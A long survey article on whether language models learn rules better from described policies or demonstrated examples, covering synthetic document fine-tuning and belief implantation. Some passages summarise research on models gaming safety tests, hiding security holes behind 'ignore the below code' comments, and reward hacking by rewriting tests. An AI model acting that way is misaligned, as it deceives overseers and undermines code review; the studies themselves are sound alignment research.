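# Teaching a language model a rule by describing it or by demonstrating it

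## Stating a rule, showing it, and what counts as installing it

A developer who wants a language model to follow a rule can train it on text that states the rule (description) or on examples of an AI assistant following it (demonstration). Researchers often call the first kind of text declarative data and the second procedural data. Either can convey a policy, which is a rule or set of rules for how a model should behave across many situations. The choice matters because no developer can write an example for every situation a model will meet. AI companies have also begun to train models on large numbers of documents about how those models should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic does this with the constitution it wrote for its Claude models.

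### How training changes a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the scale at trillions of tokens and hundreds of days on large clusters of chips. Dolma, one of the few pretraining collections open to inspection, holds three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from crawled web pages.

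A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer it. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives an example: asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue by asking for the capital of Germany, since that extends the pattern. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It uses the same loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) as pretraining, though developers typically change the weights in steps ten to a hundred times smaller. So fine-tuning on a sentence that states a refund rule makes that string of tokens more likely, and nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as an instruction.

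The data for turning a base model into an assistant comes in a chat format, in which special markers separate a system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), the user's message and the assistant's reply. Developers usually mask the prompt, so only the reply's tokens count toward the loss, and the model learns to predict replies but not user messages. Document-style text, such as an article, a memo or a story, has no roles and usually no such masking, so the model learns to predict all of it.

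### One refund rule, written two ways

Suppose a shop wants the model that answers its customers to follow this rule: the shop refunds anything returned within 30 days, except headphones the customer has opened. Stating the rule in one sentence describes it, and so does explaining it in a two-page memo.

Three demonstrations of the same rule might go as follows. A customer wants to return a $25 kettle, still sealed, after ten days, and the assistant grants the refund. Another brings back a sealed $60 lamp after 45 days, and the assistant refuses. A customer who opened a pair of $80 headphones six days after buying them asks for the money back the same day, and the assistant refuses again. Every reply is correct. Every reply is also correct under rules the shop never had in mind:

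| Case | The shop's rule | 30 days, nothing opened | Anything under $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed kettle, day 10, $25 (demonstrated) | refund | refund | refund |
| Sealed lamp, day 45, $60 (demonstrated) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Opened headphones, day 6, $80 (demonstrated) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Opened toaster, day 5, $30 (new) | refund | refuse | refund |
| Sealed fan, day 12, $90 (new) | refund | refund | refuse |

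The demonstrations also fit any time limit from 10 to 44 days, so they allow 35 versions of the shop's own rule, without counting different rules. Adding the opened toaster as a fourth demonstration would rule out the "nothing opened" reading, and adding the fan would rule out the price rule. But someone has to think of a rival rule before writing a case that excludes it, and nobody can list every rival to a real policy.

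Human teachers have the same trouble. In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares two fathers entering church with their sons. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The second boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether he could use his left hand, how quickly he should take off the hat, and whether it belongs under the seat.

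Hart then argues that the father who states the rule also leaves some cases unclear. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Rules of interpretation cannot remove this uncertainty, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart traces the problem to two human limits. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

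The refund description has gaps of both sorts. It leaves unclear whether earbuds count as headphones, whether slitting the outer box counts as opening them, and whether the 30 days run from order or delivery. A longer memo could fix those gaps. Headphones that turn out to be broken when the customer opens them are a harder case, because the owner may never have decided what to do about them.

Still, a description leaves a smaller gap than examples do. It names the features that matter (days, type of product, opened or not), and price is not among them, so the description excludes the $50 rule. Hart argues similarly that in law, the wording of a rule narrows the features worth attending to more than a precedent does. Only experiments can establish whether a description has this effect on a language model, so that it settles what later examples leave open.

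### Content versus format

Whether a text describes a rule or demonstrates it is independent of whether the text is a document or a chat, although descriptions tend to be documents and demonstrations tend to be chats. A newsletter article that sets out the refund rule is a description in document format. A short story in which a shop's assistant refuses to refund a customer's opened headphones is a demonstration in document format. The usual chat demonstration is a customer's request followed by the right reply, but a chat can also describe the rule, as when a customer asks about the refund policy and the assistant explains it.

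Some of the most prominent experiments mix description and demonstration. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied a stage between pretraining and chat training in which a model trains on documents about intended behavior. The documents dealt with a code of conduct, and by default many of them contained worked examples of an AI applying it. Success with such a corpus is evidence that training on documents works, but much weaker evidence that description alone works, so the team also built a version with some of the worked examples removed.

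Format does have effects of its own. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Training on the documents gave better scores than training on the chats on factual recall and on a test for made-up answers. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions, which come closer to measuring behavior. They suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant is a character who makes things up.

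*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, but the aim was to implant false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written articles and reports that treat the claim as ordinary knowledge. Chats worked less well than documents when only the assistant's replies counted toward the loss, but about as well when the user's messages counted too. This fits slightly poorly with the fabrication explanation, since training the model to predict the user's words too should not make the assistant look more honest. At least part of the chat format's disadvantage may come from masking the user's messages.

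The difference in content can be put more exactly. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write it as two losses. Let c be a pointer to the rule (here, the words "the shop's refund policy"), s the text of the rule, x a particular customer's case and y the right reply. Training on a description minimizes

−log p(s | c),

which makes the wording of the rule likelier after its name. Training on demonstrations minimizes

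−log p(y | c, x),

which makes the right reply likelier for a given case. The customer and the reply appear nowhere in the description loss. A model could drive it to zero, reproducing the rule word for word, and go on refunding opened headphones. Cook and colleagues argue that if behavior does change, this depends on what the rest of the training data has taught the model about how instructions relate to actions.

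### Putting the rule in the prompt

A cheaper option for the shop is to paste the rule into the system message of every conversation, which changes no weights. Picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

The contrasting term is out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is currently processing. His example is a model that immediately answers, without writing out any steps, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born (Camilo José Cela, in 1989). *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways for a model to produce the same correct output.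 It can follow an instruction in the prompt, repeat a memorized training example that matches the prompt, or draw on a training document that shares no keywords with the prompt. A model would be doing the last of these if it learned the refund rule only from a memo and then refused a customer whose message mentioned no policy.

How well a model uses information in its prompt is a poor guide to how well it uses the same information after training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, and for those in the test the name had always come before the description. When asked to name a celebrity from the description, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with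 the whole dataset in its prompt was nearly perfect. Most of their tests concern facts, but the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning in a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure. Cook and colleagues likewise found that models carry out an instruction less reliably when they learn it in training than when it is in the prompt.

The ranking of the two methods can reverse when the model is pushed to doubt what it was taught. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts through either a system prompt or training on synthetic documents, then told it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model often dropped the claim, while the document-trained model mostly kept it unless the claim was absurd.

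Even within the prompt, a description's value depends heavily on whether it can be trusted. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate this value for an ideal statistical learner on a small regression problem. A precise description that is always about the right task is worth about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten is about some other task, a precise description is worth fewer than five until demonstrations show whether it applies.

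### Seven tests for an installed rule

Whether training has installed a rule depends on what one asks the model to do. Slocum and colleagues had the same problem with facts, so they divided "belief" into things they could measure: whether the model uses the fact in distantly related contexts, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles that of a true statement. Testing for a rule of conduct requires somewhat different measures.

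1. Recitation: asked for the refund policy, the model gives the 30-day limit and the headphone exception.
2. Familiar cases: it answers correctly about a sealed blender on day 12, which is much like the kettle.
3. New kinds of case: asked to write software for a returns kiosk, with no customer in the conversation, it writes code that applies the rule.
4. Undemonstrated parts: every demonstration concerned the time limit and the exception appeared only in a description, yet the model refuses to refund opened headphones.
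5. Contrary examples: the training data also included a few chats in which the assistant refunded opened headphones, and the model still refuses.
6. Later training: the developer goes on to train the model for something else, and the rule survives.
7. Self-description: asked what it does about opened headphones, the model gives an answer that matches what it does.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize a document about its values without acting on it. Baines and colleagues produced such a model, which kept reciting and endorsing its code of conduct after it had largely stopped following it. A model can also apply a claim that it rejects in another context. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics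 problems, then correctly identified the claim as false when asked to critique a passage containing it.

Recitation is stating the rule, while self-description is reporting one's own behavior. A model that correctly states the shop's rule while refunding opened headphones passes a test of recitation, but if it adds that it always refuses such refunds, it fails on self-description. A model fine-tuned only on demonstrations might describe its habits accurately without ever having seen the rule in words. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, call this ability behavioral self-awareness and define it as accurately describing or predicting one's own learned behavior without explicit supervision. The wording of the question also matters. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude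 thinks than when they asked what it thinks itself.

All seven tests need a control model that had the same training without the description or the demonstrations. Many real shops refuse to take back opened headphones, and a base model's training data includes their returns pages, so a refusal might not come from the fine-tuning. Experimenters invent material to avoid this problem. Baines and colleagues wrote a charter for dispatching ships in an imaginary sea, and Lampinen and colleagues trained their model on sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon".

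## Acting on a rule the model has only read about

A model trained on the shop's refund memo, but on no refund conversations, has learned to predict the memo's words. It may or may not refuse the next customer who brings back opened headphones. Berglund and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in September 2023 because they were concerned about safety testing. Pretraining data includes papers that explain how researchers test models for safety, and a model that could use such a paper might pass the test on its first try and look safer than it is. Following the refund memo takes the same ability to act on something the model has only read about.

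### Ruling out the easier explanations

Evans's definition of out-of-context reasoning covers any conclusion a model reaches without writing out the reasoning. Under the narrower definition that Berglund and colleagues use, a model reasons out of context if a training document d influences its output on a prompt x, and the connection between d and x is not obvious, so that seeing it requires a real understanding of both. In their example, d is a paper that describes a labeled dataset without quoting any of the data, and x is an unlabeled item from that dataset. A model that uses the paper to guess the label is reasoning out of context, provided it would not have guessed the same label without the paper.

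A model could give the same reply by following an instruction in the prompt or repeating a memorized example. So the rule has to stay out of the prompt, and examples of the rule have to stay out of the training data. The model must also answer without first writing "the shop does not refund opened headphones", because it would then be following an instruction in its context.

### Seven chatbots and no examples

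Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country. Kakapo picks out the name in a message, Narwhal labels its sentiment, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The team fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, then asked each chatbot 100 questions by name and marked every reply right or wrong. The score is the average accuracy over the seven chatbots. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2% before any fine-tuning.

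They began with a single sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times, and trained the model on this data for up to five passes. It scored at most 6%, and one pass gave a better score than five. The team attributes even the difference between 6% and 2% to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

Then they had ChatGPT rewrite each description 300 times ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the task. They also added three more chatbots to the data, with both descriptions and worked examples, so that the model could learn that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves. The data contained no examples of the original seven doing their tasks.

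| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the seven chatbots |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One sentence per chatbot, 300 copies | at most 6% |
| Repeated sentences, plus examples from three other chatbots | no better than 2% |
| 300 paraphrases per chatbot | 17% |
| 300 paraphrases, plus examples from three other chatbots | 37% with one wording of the test prompt |
| The same, plus aliases; the test prompt gives only an alias | at most 9% |

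All the rows are for the largest GPT-3 except the last, where LLaMA-13B, a smaller model from Meta, scored best. Examples from other chatbots didn't help without paraphrases. When the examples were included, replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases was enough to beat the baseline.

The averages are less reliable than they look, because scores varied widely by task and by test prompt. With paraphrases and examples, GPT-3 scored 100% as Quokka, 70% on antonyms, 60% on calling codes, and about 10% on names and on sentiment. It scored zero on answering incorrectly and zero on answering in German, the paper's example of the ability. Quokka's task only requires attaching a memorized sentence to a name, and a model that could do only this would average 14% over the seven chatbots, close to the 17% average. Scores also ranged from 5% to 42% across seven variants of the test prompt.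 However, the effect does not rest on Quokka alone, since the team repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks and again found that accuracy rose with model size.

The alias test is the hardest. Some documents state that a company called Latent released Pangolin, others state that Pangolin answers in German, and no document that mentions Latent states what its chatbot does. The prompt then asks for a reply from Latent's AI assistant. Most scores were near zero, but under one wording of the prompt, the GPT-3 models answered in German on most questions. Since the prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", it is hard to see how the models could have done this without combining the two facts. This result also means that the zero score for German in the easier test was partly due to the prompt's wording.

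For a developer's documents about its own model to work, the model must also recognize that they are about itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model that has read what the shop's assistant does has to connect that assistant with the replies it is writing. This step is largely unnecessary in the seven-chatbot test because the prompt asks the model to answer as a named character.

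### Reciting is easier than acting

The team also asked the fine-tuned models what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts not seen in training, and searched the answers for the right keywords. With enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 reached the ceiling on this test. The small models improved much less at acting on the descriptions, so testing them only with questions about the rule would have made the training look successful.

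Small models did worse on these tasks even with the description in the prompt, so their low scores partly reflect difficulty with the tasks themselves, not just poor out-of-context reasoning. A fair test of a refund memo would therefore include a model with the memo in its system prompt, to measure how well the model can follow the rule at all.

The experiment was easy in another respect, because GPT-3's pretraining data contained many German replies, antonyms and calling codes. A description only had to link a new name to a skill the model already had. Berglund and colleagues say that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining. The refund rule falls between these two cases. Refusing a refund and counting days are both familiar, but the model has to put together this particular combination of limit and exception from the text.

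### Why rewording helps

Consider what training on the sentence "The Pangolin AI replies in German" does. Among other things it raises

p("German" | "The Pangolin AI replies in").

At test time the model needs to produce German words after the name Pangolin and a question about the weather, but it was never trained on an example of that form. Repeating the sentence describing Pangolin 300 times raises the same few probabilities. Rewriting it 300 ways makes the model predict the link between Pangolin and German from many different contexts, which may favor a connection that does not depend on exact wording. Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrasing works but leave the reason to future work.

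Independent evidence shows that what a model learns from text can be tied very closely to the wording. While working on the chatbots, two members of the team noticed that a model fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to produce the name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied this separately in *The Reversal Curse* and found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

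*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the standard test, which uses invented celebrities, as did the test on which Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored near zero. The experimenters pair names and descriptions at random so that pretraining cannot help, and they include some celebrities whose description always comes first. Given the second half of a training sentence, the model is no more likely to produce the first half than random words. A human reader sees one fact that works in both directions, but the training loss contains only the direction in the text, and nothing in the procedure ties the probability of the first half given the second to the probability of the second given the first.

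The failure depends on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal test for GLM, which is pretrained to fill in blanked-out passages, and 0% for Llama, which is pretrained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the failure persists even at trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items appear constantly and most appear rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in the other order. They also trained models on text with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and those models did far better on reversal tests.

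Word order cannot fully explain the chatbot results, because the repeated sentence failed even though it put Pangolin before German, the order the test required. The reversal results are better read as evidence of how narrowly a model can learn from a single sentence. They may also be relevant to written policies. Customers present the case first and the assistant then gives the verdict, whereas a memo often puts the verdict first ("we refuse refunds on the following items"). The experiments used names, not rules, so the parallel is a guess, but writing some sentences in each order is an easy precaution.

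### From paraphrases to documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further by changing everything around a claim as well as its wording. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the following recipe.

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with its background.
2. Draw from it a list of key facts.
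3. For each key fact, ask a language model what kinds of document might mention it online, and then for specific ideas within each kind.
4. Have the language model write several documents for each idea.
5. Have it criticize and rewrite each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
6. Fine-tune on the result, about 40,000 documents, as if they were extra pretraining data.

The team first reported that the rewriting in step 5 greatly increased how firmly models held the claim, but corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted the claim and rewriting repaired them. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly.

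For the refund rule, the universe context might describe a shop that has had this policy for years, why it treats headphones differently, how it trains new staff and what customers complain about. The documents could include a staff handbook, a consumer column and a forum thread from somebody annoyed about earbuds. To write the context, the owner also has to settle questions that a one-sentence rule leaves open.

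Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it helped a lot on tests where the model had to use the claim in another context. Plain expository text about the claim also did worse than text in the form of real documents.

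The number of documents also matters, up to a point. Models began to favor the implanted claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Writing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens cost roughly $80 with one of Anthropic's small models. For claims that are plausible to the model, training repeatedly on a much smaller set worked as well. Repetition was less effective for blatantly false claims. Agreement with one fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained on 2,000 unique documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

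### How firmly a model holds what it has read

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and sorted them by how believable they were. The claims were about events after the model's training data ended, slightly earlier events, technical falsehoods that sound right (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and absurdities such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't ask about it. A model that had read that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's yearly budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. The models mostly used what they had read, except for the absurd claims, even though a coding task looks nothing like an article about baking.

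The fine-tuned models also often defended the claims when a second model argued against them over four turns of conversation, citing details from the invented world. Letting a reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classed the implanted claims as true. But a stricter kind, built by searching for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, identified most of the claims as false. It missed only the most believable ones, including every claim about events after the training data ended.

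How likely the model thought a claim was before training was a good predictor of success, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures. If the same holds for rules, a description will install a policy more easily when the policy resembles what assistants already do. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, since they studied isolated facts and name normative beliefs as a gap in their work. Facts and rules affect behavior differently. A false baking temperature changes the oven code because the model already writes working code and the temperature is one input to it. A refund rule has to change which reply the model gives, and the model has no established habit of applying such a rule.

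The model that used a false law of gravity is not the only one to act on a claim it could identify as false. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When shown this claim next to the truth, the model almost always picked the truth. But when a system prompt told it to hide security holes in its code, it sometimes added such comments, which would have made the holes easy to find. Putting the claim in the system prompt, without the training, worked as well.

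### Why the knowledge may not surface

Reports from people who use the technique are less encouraging about action than the smart oven example. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, published working notes titled *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. One of its biggest difficulties was that a model could answer direct questions about the implanted facts but show no trace of them in its reasoning and actions on the actual test. In an invented example from the notes, a model has read that EU regulators prefer defensive programming, and a user asks it to refactor a TypeScript backend, but nothing in the request points to regulators.

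The two sets of results probably differ because of how closely the prompt matches the subject of the documents. A prompt about a smart oven for cakes helps the model recall documents about cake temperatures because they share a subject. In Apollo's tests, the prompt and the documents often did not. A prompt about a returns kiosk would likewise cue a refund rule, but the model would have to recall a company rule against naming suppliers while writing a marketing email, when nothing in the request relates to the memo containing the rule.

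Some of the difficulty comes from a deliberate training choice. By default, synthetic document training makes a model bring up its new knowledge even in unrelated conversations. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. To prevent this, they put a short tag at the start of each document, excluded the tag from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then tends to raise the subject only after the tag. Apollo wanted the knowledge to surface without a tag, so it dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. It also wrote documents closer to the test situation and tried putting the test prompts themselves in front of the documents. Adding the test prompts raised recall the most, but it made some models write like raw web text and badly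 damaged them as assistants, so Apollo largely stopped doing it.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled measurement in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained models on documents describing a habit, such as promoting themselves or slipping concern for animals into answers, and had another model grade 200 replies for signs of it. They also measured whether the trained models treated the invented companies and products in the documents as real. They compared two procedures. The usual one trains the finished chat model on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, trains the base model on them and then adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

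| Model and procedure | Belief in the invented entities | Habit score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no documents | 25% | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B, documents on the chat model | 95% | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 98% | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no documents | 39% | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, documents on the chat model | 95% | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 98% | 43 |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between 95 and 61 means little in itself. The Llama rows are more informative because grafting slightly raised belief but cut the habit by almost half, with the same documents in both cases. Whatever makes a model accept a document's world as real is not enough to make it behave as the document describes.

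The usual procedure also had a side effect: models trained on documents about invented companies became more likely to treat other fictions as real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. With grafting, these figures were 25% and 18%. Tagging the documents, as Slocum and colleagues do, also removed most of the effect, but it lowered the habit score by about 13 points under the usual procedure.

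### Rules that forbid

Many rules that developers care about are prohibitions, and these pose a special problem for description. Training on the sentence "the assistant never refunds opened headphones" makes the phrase "refunds opened headphones" more likely after "the assistant never". Whether the model learns the prohibition or mainly an association between the assistant and the forbidden act depends on how much "never" influences its behavior with a customer, when the word doesn't appear in the conversation.

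Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, come close to testing this. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that check one's code. They trained models on documents about either a Claude that hacks often or a Claude that never does. Both sets discuss the behavior without giving examples, and related keywords appear about equally often in each, so if a model learned only to associate Claude with the topic, its hacking rate should have moved in the same direction after either set. The largest model in their main series hacked in 4.7% of replies before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents about a hacking Claude, and 3.5% after training on the other set instead. The corresponding figures for a Haiku model were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Hacking rates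 generally moved in the direction the documents described, although the reductions were small and one weaker model showed none.

The models' written reasoning changed differently. Hu and colleagues counted how often it focused on maximizing reward. In the largest model, this rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, but it also rose to 2.2% after training on documents about a Claude that never hacks. They trace the smaller increase to some of those documents, which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and the model picked up some of that focus on reward.

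Their denying documents also described a Claude that aims to do what the user intends, which gives the model something to do instead. A bare prohibition such as "Never refund opened headphones" does not specify whether the assistant should offer an exchange, pass the customer to a manager or just apologize, so the forbidden refund may be the only action the text names. A memo saying that the assistant declines the refund, explains the hygiene reason and offers a repair puts the wanted reply into the training text.

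## Descriptions and demonstrations in the same training data

A shop that trains its assistant on a new refund memo will probably also train it on last year's customer chats, and the memo may contain an exception that never came up in those chats. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a language model trained on many London weather reports and on scientific papers predicting that the climate will warm. If asked for a London weather report from 2050, the model could copy the temperatures in the old reports or raise them to fit the papers. Earlier experiments had shown that models can act on descriptions, but had not tested descriptions that conflict with a pattern in the examples.

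### A weak pull against the examples

Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on 24 short chats. In half of them, a user asks about a body part ("How can I deal with an ear that's infected?") and the assistant refuses, starting with "Sorry". In the other half, the user asks about an object, such as a broken chair, and the assistant gives advice, starting with "Sure".

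They kept four more body parts and four more objects out of the chats. For these items, the training data contained only descriptions of how chatbots should respond to questions about them, worded in 200 different ways. Chatbots were supposed to answer questions about half of the items and refuse questions about the other half, so some descriptions went against the pattern in the chats. The descriptions were plain statements outside the chat format, and none appeared in the prompt at test time.

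The chats alone taught the pattern well. A model trained only on them gave the expected first word for 95% of the held-out items, and its median probability of starting with "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. To measure how far the descriptions shifted this, Meinke and Evans used log-odds. The odds of "Sure" are its probability divided by the probability of "Sorry", and the effect of a description is

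s × [ log( p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry) ) − log( p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry) ) ].

D is the model trained only on demonstrations, M is the model trained on both demonstrations and descriptions, and s is +1 if the described behavior is giving advice and −1 if it is refusing. A positive value means the odds moved toward the described behavior. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

Over 20 training runs the mean effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. If the model has a 1% chance of answering about a body part, adding 0.58 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.79 and raises the chance to 1.8%. The paper's text gives 3%, but that would take a shift of 1.12 nats, and even the top of the confidence interval gives only 2.5%. At either 1.8% or 3%, a user asking about the body part would almost always get a refusal.

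The same shift in log-odds would raise a model's chance of answering from 50% to 64%. Log-odds measure how strongly the descriptions influence the model, but the resulting change in probability also depends on how strongly the examples have already trained it toward one behavior. In this test, the examples had done so very strongly.

### Teachers in Italy

Chat models came in only a few sizes, so Meinke and Evans built a second task to test whether larger models give more weight to descriptions. The models learned to write one-line profiles of teachers, starting with "Male" or "Female". In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Half of the runs reversed this pattern. The descriptions stated that almost all teachers in a country missing from the demonstrations, such as Italy, were women. A model that followed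 the European pattern would make 20% of its Italian teachers women, while one that followed the descriptions would make about 90% of them women. As before, the descriptions appeared only in the training data.

| Effect of descriptions, in nats | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
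| Prompt names the capital instead of the country | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

An effect of 0.52 nats would move a model from 20% women to about 30%, and Llama-2 7B's effect of 1.46 nats would move it to 52%. Getting from 20% to 90% would take 3.6 nats. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects. The largest GPT-3 has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest but shows less than twice the effect, the 1.3B model shows a smaller effect than the 0.4B model, and the smaller Llama shows more of an effect than the bigger one. Berglund and colleagues had found that bigger models were clearly better at acting on descriptions of chatbots, so Meinke and Evans expected larger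 models to follow descriptions more often, but they found no strong evidence of this.

The lower rows of the table are controls for a simpler explanation. A model that has often seen "Italy" and "female" in the same sentence might produce "Female" after "Italy" without having learned what the sentences state. To guard against this, about half of the descriptions stated the fact in reverse ("scarcely any male teachers"), which places the wrong word next to the country. The team also tested models on capital cities that the descriptions never named. They tried descriptions that named only a country's largest cities, and others that used "men" and "women" so that the target words never occurred beside the country. In a last control, run only on Llama-2 7B, the profile gave the teacher's name before the gender, so the model had to commit to a gender by choosing a name. The effect in that control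 was 0.87 nats.

The effect survived in nearly every case, which simple word matching cannot explain, but it also shrank in nearly every case. Some of the shrinkage is reasonable, since a claim about teachers in Milan is weaker evidence about Italy than a claim about Italy, but some of the original effect may have been word matching.

A third set of tasks used weather reports and gave mixed results. GPT-3 learned that months grow rainier from January to October, and descriptions of November or December as sunny or rainy shifted its reports by 0.34 nats, roughly from a 20% chance of rain to 26%. When rain depended instead on whether the year was even or odd, the model extended the pattern to new years but the descriptions had almost no effect (−0.01 nats), though that test had only four runs.

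These results are from 2023 and come from short templated descriptions and models that are weak by current standards, so the effect sizes are mostly of historical interest. Slocum and colleagues' far larger and more varied collections of documents changed what models did on related tasks much more. But the finding that examples tend to outweigh descriptions has held up better than the effect sizes. In a 2026 test by Baines and colleagues, a 2% share of contrary examples outweighed a large body of documents.

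### Which descriptions a model learns to rely on

Meinke and Evans's descriptions did not name a source. In real training data, some sources are more reliable than others, and examples in the same data can show which. Berglund and colleagues tested this with 60 invented chatbots. Each description was attributed to one of two invented news outlets, TechNews or BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained further descriptions with no outlet attached, which the team called demonstrations. These agreed with one outlet or the other. The team then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20 chatbots.

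| Share of demonstrations that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 50% neither outlet is better, so we would expect a score near half. At 75% the model almost always followed TechNews, rather than in proportion to its record, which would be three times out of four.

The descriptions were only in the training data here too, but in the test the model just had to name each chatbot's task, not do it. Early experiments that required the model to act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive. So this is evidence that a model can learn which outlet's description to repeat, but not that it can learn to follow that description.

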